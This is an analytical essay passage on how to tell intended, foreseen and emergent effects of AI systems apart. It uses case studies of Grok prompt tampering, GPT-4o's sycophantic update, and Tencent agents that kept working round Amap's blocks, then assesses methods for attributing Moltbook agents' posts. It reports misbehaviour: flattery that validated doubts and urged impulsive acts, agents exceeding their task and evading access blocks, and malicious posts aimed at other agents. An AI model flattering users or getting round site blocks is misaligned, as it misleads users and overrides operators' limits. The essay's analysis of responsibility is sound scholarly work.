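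An effect's grade depends on whose knowledge and wishes are considered. If an engineer intends an effect that her employer has forbidden, it is intended for her and perhaps unforeseen for the firm. The last grade concerns what people do after an effect appears, so it can include accidents. The grades also don't cover effects that require two or three design choices within one system, none of which would be enough alone.

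### Invisible hands and hidden hands

People often misjudge whether something was planned, and they can be wrong in either direction. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, coined the term "invisible-hand explanation" for an account of how something that looks planned came about without a plan. He later described two processes that can produce such patterns, one of which is an equilibrium process, where each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of the parts nearby. Neighbourhoods can become segregated in this way even if every family would happily live on a mixed street and moves only to avoid being heavily outnumbered, because each move changes the mix for those who stay. The pricing programs that learned not to undercut each other also fit this description.

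A filtering process eliminates whatever does not fit a pattern. A charity might try a hundred versions of an appeal, keep whichever raises the most money, and end up with one that exaggerates the suffering, although nobody set out to exaggerate.

A hidden-hand explanation does the opposite, by showing that events that look accidental or unconnected were planned. If three restaurants on one street get terrible reviews in the same month, readers may blame the cooking until they learn that the owner of a fourth wrote them all. Both terms describe only how something came about, not whether it is good or bad. An invisible hand can produce a segregated city or a thriving market, and a hidden hand may belong to someone arranging a surprise party.

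In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems and called it an attack, which usually implies a plan. Days later OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended.

AI agents could also make it harder to spot when someone is secretly directing events. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, imagines criminals who divide a bank fraud among several agents. One searches social media for people who are easy to deceive, another befriends them, a third gets their credentials and a fourth moves the money. Someone who saw only the friendly messages might notice nothing criminal.

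### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, for a player's statistics. Grok answered, then went into a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this behavior lasted a few hours.

xAI traced what looked like a malfunction in Grok to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before any conversation starts. The change, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI said that one of its employees had made it, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for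 ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the employee bypassed the company's review process and that xAI reversed the edit.

If this account is right, someone intended the influence, though not the company. Whoever edited the prompt presumably wanted Grok to express a view on South Africa but probably did not want it to lecture baseball fans, so some of the effect was probably unintended. The account comes only from xAI, and The Decoder (2025) points out that the company had already blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an incident in February. A company that knows its staff can bypass its checks and does not fix the problem has to some extent accepted the risk of another such edit. Matt Gonzales of eWeek notes that Musk had made statements about the treatment of white farmers, which is a reason to wonder how unwelcome the edit was but is not evidence of who made it.

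In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and identified three lines that instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to repeat the extremism of the posts it was replying to.

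This is the best example here of a single design choice causing an unforeseen effect, because the company could identify the update and test the wording. A columnist in MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* thought the change was more deliberate. Musk had promised that users would notice a difference, and xAI's published instructions already told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. The two accounts are partly compatible. Whoever wrote the line telling Grok not to worry about offending people must have expected and accepted some offence, or even intended it, but the worst replies, such as praise for Hitler, could still have been a surprise.

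### Why Grok looked up its owner's opinions

A few days later, users noticed that the new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before giving its opinion. Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

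Willison thought a secret instruction to follow Musk was unlikely, although Musk's ownership of xAI made it the obvious explanation. Grok readily printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran several other searches and returned a long comparison table. Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". An instruction to follow Musk would probably have produced more consistent results. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and that this often led it to check what Musk thought.

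xAI soon gave a similar explanation. Asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. The searches were not limited to one topic. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* mentions abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango did not lead Grok to Musk.

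If xAI's account is correct, this case falls between the grades, because the behaviour needed a model that associated itself with Musk, a tool for searching his posts, and a question that asked for Grok's own view. All of this happened within one chatbot, so the behaviour did not come from interaction between separate systems either. xAI's remedy was to add a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Even if this worked, it would not show that the line's absence had caused the behaviour.

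Separate systems did contribute to another fault that xAI reported at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and sometimes gave that as its name. An earlier Grok's output had reached a later version through people's jokes. Willison records that xAI then told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for it. This is a small example of an effect that arises only from interaction, since neither version had an instruction to use the name and cutting the connection removed the fault.

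### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too quick to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short-lived change in its manner could have influenced many people.

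Part of the cause was how OpenAI trains its models. Near the end of training, a model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals may measure correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to improve the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

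To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and each of three new changes happens to add 1.5. With one change, a flattering answer still loses 1.5 points, and with two it breaks even. With all three it gains 1.5, so training starts to reward flattery. Testers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the reward, so it would be arbitrary to blame one in particular.

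Earlier the same week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed a single mistake, which was focusing too much on short-term feedback. On that account, the flattery was an unforeseen effect of one design choice. The later account describes a combination of choices within one model, which resembles interaction between separate systems but is not the same thing. Neither explanation suggests that anyone wanted the model to flatter people.

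It is harder to say whether OpenAI foresaw the flattery. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Its other tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The company knew of the general danger but did not expect this particular result, so "foreseen and accepted" would be too harsh, but it had more warning than "unforeseen" suggests.

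OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It would have had a commercial reason to wait, since users had rated the update well. Ratings like these, and those that Sharma and colleagues studied, can act as one of Nozick's filters, because training that favours whatever pleases people tends to favour flattery, even though no one has asked for it.

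### The agents and the zoo

In October 2026, a research group called the Swarmchasers reported on a "fleet" of AI agents running on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The agents were trying to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. One of their questions was which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use.

The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that the researchers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. When Amap blocked the agents' ordinary requests, they looked for other ways to get the answer. Most attempts failed, but a few returned information, such as figures on arrivals at the zoo. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main safeguards. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, uses "rogue" for an agent that acts outside the bounds of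 its task. For example, she says in Mint that an agent asked to check a bank balance but not given the login details should not hack into the bank.

The researchers concluded that each agent was working individually, although thousands of attempts on one company's service could easily look like an organised campaign or a strategy the agents had worked out together. Tencent's review found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, and that some had browsed the web in ways it did not intend.

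What the agents say about themselves should carry less weight. The researchers suspected that the agents had read their report after one used "fleet", a word the researchers had coined for the group. They added text that only a machine would notice, with directions to an inbox, and received about ten messages. A New York Times reporter then questioned the agents. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of his article, quotes a reply in which an agent denied being part of a coordinated group and said it was a single assistant with a factual question to answer. But the agent also said it was Claude, which the researchers doubted. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, they thought it more likely that Tencent had used instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell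 a model to call itself "Claude Code".

If the researchers and Tencent are right about coordination, the behaviour did not arise from interaction between the agents, and disconnecting them from one another would have changed nothing. The agents behaved alike much as ten identical hiring programs turn down the same applicant. Each had a question to answer, the tools to keep trying, and apparently nothing that reliably made it give up. On Tencent's account the behaviour was unforeseen, but it is hard to attribute to any one choice. Tencent said it was strengthening controls on network access and monitoring its agents more closely. Other companies had built the models and could perhaps have trained them to accept a refusal. The only effect anyone plainly intended was the agents' correspondence, since the researchers had set up the inbox to receive it.

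### If people built everything, is anything emergent?

A sceptic could object that nothing in these cases was truly emergent. People gave Grok a search tool, chose OpenAI's reward signals, and sent agents onto the web with a question about a zoo. As the subheading of 404 Media's article on Grok puts it, "Large language models are reflections of the people who program them." A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, also warns on moral grounds that ascribing human motives to AI shifts responsibility away from those who build and deploy it.

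xAI, OpenAI and Tencent each conducted its own investigation and concluded that it had not intended what happened. A company has an interest in reaching that conclusion, so outsiders should want more evidence than its word.

But people can make all the choices that lead to a result without choosing the result itself. Drivers in a traffic jam all decided to drive, but none of them decided to cause a jam. The economist Friedrich Hayek, drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson, described such outcomes as "the result of human action but not of human design". If choosing to connect systems made every consequence intended, then engineers who built a road would intend every crash on it, and intent would no longer distinguish a murderer from a careless driver who kills someone.

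The objection treats two questions as one: who is responsible for an effect, and whether anyone intended it. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day and sets fire to his neighbour's barn is responsible for the barn, although he only wanted to clear a field. The neighbour deserves compensation either way, and the law can hold a company liable for harm it did not intend. But intent matters for preventing the next fire, because a careless farmer needs a rule about wind, while one who wanted the barn gone will find another way if he can't burn stubble.

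xAI's two remedies show why the distinction matters in practice. After the edit in May, it promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. These measures suit a case in which an employee slips in an instruction. They could not have stopped Grok 4 from looking up Musk's posts, because there was apparently no such instruction for a reviewer to reject. Stopping that required a change to the instructions everyone had already approved. Had the company treated both problems as sabotage, it would have spent July looking for a culprit, and had it treated both as quirks of the model, the employee could have edited the prompt again.

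### Malice and accident

Campedelli makes a related distinction between two ways groups of AI agents can come to break rules or laws. In maliciously aligned systems, people deliberately build agents to pursue illicit goals, and the agents do as instructed. Either a single such agent spreads bad behaviour through a wider network, or the whole network serves a criminal purpose. In unplanned emergent deviance, harmful behaviour arises unpredictably from interactions among agents designed for legitimate ends. He gives algorithmic price collusion as a real example, and a hypothetical one in which financial assistants managing clients' investments learn through their interactions that they can profit from loopholes or deception.

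He describes human responsibility as direct for malicious systems and "indirect/diffuse" for unplanned ones. This works well for colluding price programs, where many firms each contribute a little, but less well for the flattering update, which nobody planned but for which a single company was responsible. And if a gang split a fraud among dozens of agents rented from different providers, investigators might struggle to work out who was behind it, even though the crime was intended. How far responsibility is spread depends on how many people contributed to an effect and what records they left, and neither follows from whether anyone intended it.

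The split also leaves out intermediate cases. An operator that expects its agents to annoy other websites and runs them anyway is not malicious, but the annoyance is not entirely unplanned. The split does not cover well-meant control either, such as that of the robots in Williamson's story, which obey exactly the directive their inventor wanted. Campedelli does not particularly need these categories because he is writing about crime, but a council trying to understand its traffic system would need them.

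The sceptic could also argue that an operator may honestly be surprised the first time its agents exceed their task, but that this changes with experience. After several widely reported incidents, an operator that gives similar agents similar freedom can still be surprised by the details, such as the zoo, but hardly by the fact that the agents exceeded their task. The same behaviour can therefore change from unforeseen to foreseen and accepted between one year and the next, without any change in the software.

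### When keeping an effect makes it a design

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is known for his work on "nudges", features of a choice that steer people without forbidding anything. He argues that it matters little whether a planner designed the setting in which people choose or it evolved by itself, as a spontaneous order. He grants that long-lived customs may be trustworthy because they have survived. But in a passage quoted in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), he says that anyone committed to spontaneous orders is also committed to a particular role for government, with its own nudges, so in this sense leaving things alone is also a decision. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* replies that spontaneous orders deserve more credit, since the market economy has lifted more people out of poverty in the past century than anything else.

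The reply concerns whether unplanned arrangements are good, while Sunstein's argument concerns whether they stay unplanned once somebody is in charge of them, so both can be right. If the council in the second imaginary city found that the hauliers' routing programs had halved the traffic outside a school, the council would be sensible to keep the effect and would then share responsibility for it.

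An effect does not become designed as soon as someone notices it. Suppose a town's landlords all use rent-setting software from the same vendor, and their programs, by reacting to one another, raise rents by a tenth. One landlord works out what is happening, but she can't end it, because the other landlords' programs would keep rents high even if she switched off her own. Then the vendor works it out. It could change the program for everybody but does nothing for a week while its engineers check the figures. This is an ordinary delay; OpenAI took two days to respond to the flattery. If the vendor confirms the effect and leaves the program alone because a fix would be expensive, it has accepted the higher rents, but if it does so because they attract customers, it has adopted them as an aim.

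One way to tell whether a vendor has merely accepted an effect or adopted it as a goal is to ask what the vendor would do if the effect disappeared. If an unrelated update brought rents back down and the vendor did nothing, it had only accepted the higher rents. If its engineers tried to restore them, the vendor was by then designing for high rents, whatever their origin. OpenAI, by contrast, removed the flattery and then added tests to keep it from returning.

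The power to end an effect can be a matter of degree. A company that can restore last week's version of a system chooses everything the current version does by keeping it, but a council that would struggle to replace its traffic system has not chosen everything that system does in the same way. The longer the council puts off replacing it, however, the more its inability to act results from its own earlier decisions.

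Filters create a harder problem, because a firm can keep an effect without noticing it. An app's makers might test new versions every week and keep whichever brings in the most money. Suppose one version happens to make lonely users anxious when they close it, so they stay longer and spend more. That version wins its test, and so do later versions with the same effect. The makers chose the filter but look only at revenue, so they could keep the effect for years and truthfully deny ever intending it. The denial would be a much weaker defence if a staff member had suggested checking how users felt and the makers had preferred not to know.

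## What behaviour alone can show about its origin

An app's makers can search their own test results and messages to find out whether anyone wanted lonely users to stay online. Outsiders usually see only what a system does, and must work out from that whether a person ordered it, a design choice caused it, or several systems produced it together. In early 2026 a new website gave outsiders millions of posts to study but very little information about who was behind them.

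### A religion among agents

Moltbook is an online forum, modelled on Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets people set up an agent on their own computer. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some wrote about whether they were conscious, and some founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Others wrote manifestos against humanity or proposed a language that only agents would understand. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* described the agents as talking to one another "all without human intervention".

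Doubts arose within days. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open and that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents it claimed. According to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, a Wiz researcher, Nagli, said that his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts. He also pointed out that anyone with an API key, a kind of password for programs, could post their own words in an agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into three viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026) reports that he traced two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the post in the third did not exist. Peter Girnus says he wrote a widely shared manifesto himself in 20 minutes, although Complex's *Moltbook,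 a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* leaves open whether this is true.

People could fake an agent's post, and some evidently did. But a handful of exposed fakes doesn't show how much of the site people were writing.

### Reading the gaps between posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human involvement from when agents posted. OpenClaw activates an agent at set intervals, a mechanism known as the heartbeat. Each time, the agent reads the site, decides whether to post, then stays inactive until the next activation. Li reasoned that an agent would post at fairly even intervals if left alone, and at irregular times if a person was telling it to post.

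Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between an agent's posts typically are from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which puts agents that post hourly and agents that post daily on the same scale. If an agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours. The coefficient is then about 0.02, and the agent looks as if it runs on a schedule. An agent with gaps of 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 3.3 hours has the same mean, but its standard deviation is about 4.8 hours and its coefficient about 1.2. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left those in between unresolved.

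The data covered 14 days and included 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents. Li could calculate a coefficient only for the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, and classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral. A security breach had forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when it reopened on 3 February it had reset agents' login credentials. Li expected a theme to fade after the shutdown if people were pushing it, because they would have to reconnect their agents before they could continue.

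| Theme | Timing of the first account to post on it | Fall in its share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
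| A secret language | Unclassifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the consciousness claims, religion and manifestos were probably human performances. Three themes traced to accounts with irregular timing. The abstract gives four because it includes the manifestos, which faded most after the shutdown. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted by Complex, listed three themes as irregular, one as mixed and two as unclassifiable.

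The fading of these themes is weak evidence that humans started them. Talk of "my human" fell almost fourfold, yet Li attributes that talk to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Jokes about a lobster church might have lost their appeal within a week whoever started them. Li also found the first posts by searching for keywords, including "awareness" and "existence", so the first account to use a word may not have helped make the theme popular.

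### The shutdown as a test

Li had no posts of known origin against which to check the timing method. Promotional wording and similar signs of human influence in the posts were almost unrelated to timing, with an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and so were the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li suggests that these signs capture different kinds of human involvement, since a person could set an agent to advertise on a regular schedule. That is possible, but it leaves the timing method without their support, and Li says its validation rests mainly on the shutdown.

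The paper gives two accounts of what happened when Moltbook reopened. In one, human-influenced agents returned first, because people had to log agents in again. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. In the other, scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and returned before people did. The paper offers this as the reason 47.9% of the agents active between 3 and 6 February looked autonomous, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. The percentages cover different periods, so both could be accurate, but the explanations contradict each other about whether somebody had to log the scheduled agents in. It is also unclear how 36.9% of agents "overall" could be irregular when the main result is 54.8%.

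The shutdown may have distorted the coefficients themselves. Suppose a scheduled agent posts every four hours, with ten posts before a 44-hour gap and ten after it. Its other eighteen gaps last four hours each, which gives a coefficient of about 1.5, so Li's method would count it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but no correction for the shutdown. Agents that came back quickly had probably posted before it, so many of them would have this long gap in their records. A calculation that starts on 3 February would leave the gap out, and the same agents would look regular. This could produce both of Li's results without any difference in who was running the agents.

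Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the times given for its start and end are about 68 hours apart. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes Moltbook posts dated 1 and 2 February, and Li's own counts include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li acknowledges that the study took under three weeks from data collection to manuscript and that errors may remain.

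### Irregular, but too fast for people

Timing can be irregular without any human intervention. An agent may wake on schedule but find nothing worth saying. If it posts on a fraction p of its wake-ups, at random, the coefficient of variation of its gaps is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one wake-up in ten has a coefficient of 0.95, just short of Li's threshold for human influence. Lewis lists other reasons for an agent to act off schedule. Another agent may mention it, the site may limit how often it can post, its owner may run out of credit with the model's provider, or someone may close the laptop it runs on. An agent that posts every hour from nine to five and then goes silent until morning has a coefficient of about 1.8. ETV Bharat reports that posting on Moltbook followed human waking hours, which is consistent with people writing the posts but also with people turning their computers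 on.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of a 40-day period. They classed 99 of them as irregular, yet the median gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, and for many it was under one minute. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across all 100, about a quarter of the gaps were shorter than a second. Most of the agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, as a program does when it handles a batch of tasks and then waits. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and set their threshold at 0.7, so their figures do not directly contradict Li's, which leave comments out. But they do show that software can produce an irregular rhythm.

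Lewis concludes that regularity can settle where behaviour came from, but irregularity is only evidence. One of Lewis's examples may bear directly on Li's table. Li traces the consciousness theme to a post of 28 January about "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and thinks its sophistication suggests careful human writing. The description closely fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent called Dominus that Lewis lists. On the night of 28 January, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, too soon for anyone to have typed it. If the two posts are the same, the account that Li's method marks as human-influenced was running at least partly on its own.

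Such speed shows only that no person typed the comments as they appeared. Lewis argues further that the timing of three agents rules out human puppeteering. One is eudaemon_0, whose post "The humans are screenshotting us" was among those that newspapers picked up. It once posted two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second. But it wrote mostly about how agents can trust one another, and its regular job was building a security tool for agents for its user. A standing instruction to discuss that subject would produce the same timing. Regular posting doesn't rule out human direction either, since a person can dictate a manifesto and schedule it for noon each day.

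Research on agents that browse the web suggests that timing is better at revealing which program is acting. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that classifiers could identify the language model driving a browser, mainly from how long it paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. Random delays made a classifier less reliable if it had been trained on records without them, but one retrained on delayed records could handle them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that ChatGPT's gaps between requests varied most, while Claude worked quickly and Gemini slowly, both at a steady pace. On Li's reasoning, ChatGPT's agent might look more human than Gemini's. An inspector could use such patterns to establish that a certain model had made a booking, but not whether the agent's owner had asked for it.

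### The attribution conjecture

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that better tools cannot solve this problem for individual posts. For each post p they define a hidden value z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post by itself and 1 if a person directed it. An observer sees the post's text, timing and community, and the votes and replies it gets. Their "agent attribution" conjecture is that z is not identifiable from these observations, meaning that no amount of such data would determine its value for a particular post.

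They support the conjecture with a construction:

1. Take any post that an agent produced by itself.
2. Write a private instruction that asks an agent for a post on that topic, in that style, in that community and at that time. Instructions can be as detailed as their writer likes, up to dictating every word.
3. An agent that follows the instruction produces the same post. Readers cannot see the instruction, so they have no reason to vote or reply differently.
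4. Both values of z therefore fit everything the observer can see.

The founding post of Crustafarianism announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Li thinks its absurdity and oddly specific number are typical of human invention. But a language model trained on many jokes about cults could write this on its own or on a person's instructions. Studying the wording more closely would not rule out either possibility.

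Direction ranges from an instruction to "be helpful" to a dictated text. Zerhoudi and colleagues consider only these two extremes, reasoning that an observer who cannot tell them apart cannot make finer distinctions either.

The construction shows that a hidden instruction is always possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose that agents under orders advertise their owners' products 20 times as often as agents left alone. An observer who starts at even odds and then sees such an advertisement should be about 95% sure that somebody ordered it. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can classify individual actions, which is too strong if it means that observers must always stay at even odds. But estimating the ratio, here assumed to be 20, requires a set of posts whose origin is already known. Neither Li nor Zerhoudi and colleagues had such a set.

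They describe one exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted by itself. Suppose an earthquake strikes at 14:00 and an agent posts the town's name four seconds later. Its owner could not have ordered that post after the earthquake, but could have told the agent the week before to comment on every earthquake, or to claim that each one was a government plot. A slow reaction shows nothing, because an agent acting by itself may also take hours to respond.

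Evidence that an operator directed an agent is sometimes easier to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the posts for private details such as passwords, locations and the identity of an agent's operator, and found them in 26.8% of posts. They treat these leaks as possible traces of an operator's instructions, but add that the absence of a leak proves nothing. Even a leak is ambiguous, because an agent with access to its owner's files could reveal an address that nobody had told it to mention.

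The conjecture applies only while the configuration stays private. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that readers could attribute some of the posts if Moltbook published each agent's instructions.

### What large numbers of agents reveal

An observer who cannot classify any single post may still be able to compare groups of agents. By Hoeffding's bound, if a sample contains n independent agents, the probability that the share with a given trait differs from the true share by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 18,750 agents, the chance of an error of more than one percentage point is below 5%.

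Zerhoudi and colleagues formed two groups of about that size. They ranked agents by five signals, including a verified email address, a proven link to an owner and a reputation score, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. About 18% of the better-verified agents were "one-shot" accounts, against 52% of the others. The better-verified agents also posted in more communities and received more upvotes per post (2.71 against 1.73). The difference in upvotes is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reputation score used to rank the agents resembles Reddit's, which depends on upvotes. Many agents also share an owner, so they are not independent, and the estimates are less precise than the bound suggests.

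None of this shows which group people directed more closely. Someone who verifies an agent may be leaving a carefully built system to run by itself or may be using it to advertise a product. An observer would again need some agents of known origin to infer from verification how closely people direct an agent.

Comparing agents with their owners gives more evidence of where the agents' behaviour comes from. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the writing of 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, emotional tone and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when their owners had given them no public description. Pairs that matched on one kind of feature also tended to match on others. Luo and colleagues think that agents pick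 up their owners' habits from everyday use, through the files they read and the requests they receive.

If so, a post can reflect a particular person who neither ordered it nor knew about it. A bad-tempered political agent may have an owner who never mentioned politics to it but asked it to draft many angry letters. Neither of the two values in the attribution conjecture fits this case well, because the agent is neither following an instruction nor independent of its owner. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, however, because an agent without a public description may still have detailed private instructions, which Luo and colleagues could not see. They could therefore show that owners influence their agents, but not exactly how.

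Comparing accounts can also expose coordination. Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and almost all their activity fell on a single day. Li infers that one person controlled all four. Unconnected programs that check the same feed at the same moment could also comment within seconds of each other, and Li admits that the comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. But four unconnected accounts are unlikely to have all posted so heavily on 5 February and then stopped, so the most likely explanation is a common controller, or at least a common plan.

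Other patterns do not help to show whether people or programs chose what to say, because people produce them too. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active Moltbook agents. As in human communities, a few accounts and posts received most of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time in a similar way.

Behaviour is easier to explain with other evidence about its cause. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch and follow the site's public instruction files. *Form Without Function* used 41 archived copies to date six changes to these files. When the site imposed hard limits, such as a cap on posting, behaviour changed at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the agents' checklist. Posts per day halved after a redesign in March, but someone who saw only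 the posts might have concluded that the agents had collectively lost interest.

For some purposes the origin hardly matters. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) classed 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts as malicious, for example because they tried to steal passwords or get other agents to run harmful commands. 10a Labs says these findings do not depend on whether agents or people wrote the posts. That is right for an owner whose agent is about to read one, but someone trying to stop the posts would need to know whether to look for a person or change a program.

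### Testing for a collective

Even if an observer could establish that a group of agents was acting as one, this would not show that the group's behaviour was emergent in the sense used here, meaning that nobody had specified it. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test for whether a group is acting as one, and the experiment also shows why passing such a test does not establish emergence in this sense.

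The test uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Let Xₖ,ₜ be what agent k does in round t, and let Vₜ be some feature of the whole group in that round, such as the sum of its guesses. Riedl's "practical criterion" is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

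S is how well the group's present state predicts its next state, minus the sum of how well each member's present action predicts the group's next state. If S is above zero, the group's present state carries information about its future that the members' actions don't provide individually.

Suppose two agents each choose left or right in every round. Each agent's choices look random by themselves, but the two choose the same side in odd rounds and opposite sides in even rounds. Let V be whether they match. V alternates, so its present value predicts the next one perfectly, which provides one bit of information. Neither agent's choice alone predicts anything, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents alternate between left and right together, and let V be the side they choose. V again predicts its next value perfectly, but so does each agent's choice, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These agents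 are just as well coordinated, but each carries the same information. A positive S is therefore a sign of collective structure, but a negative S does not rule it out.

Riedl tried the test on groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 203 and all ten agents always guess the same number, the total can be 200 or 210 but never 203, so the group swings back and forth. To win, some agents must guess higher than others, although nobody has told them which agents should.

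The three conditions each had 200 groups, and all used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first gave the agents only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do and how their own actions might affect the group.

By the practical criterion, all three conditions showed signs of collective structure after correction for the upward bias of such measures in small samples. The strong result comes from combining all the groups, and the evidence is much less clear in individual groups. Only about 3.5% of them passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

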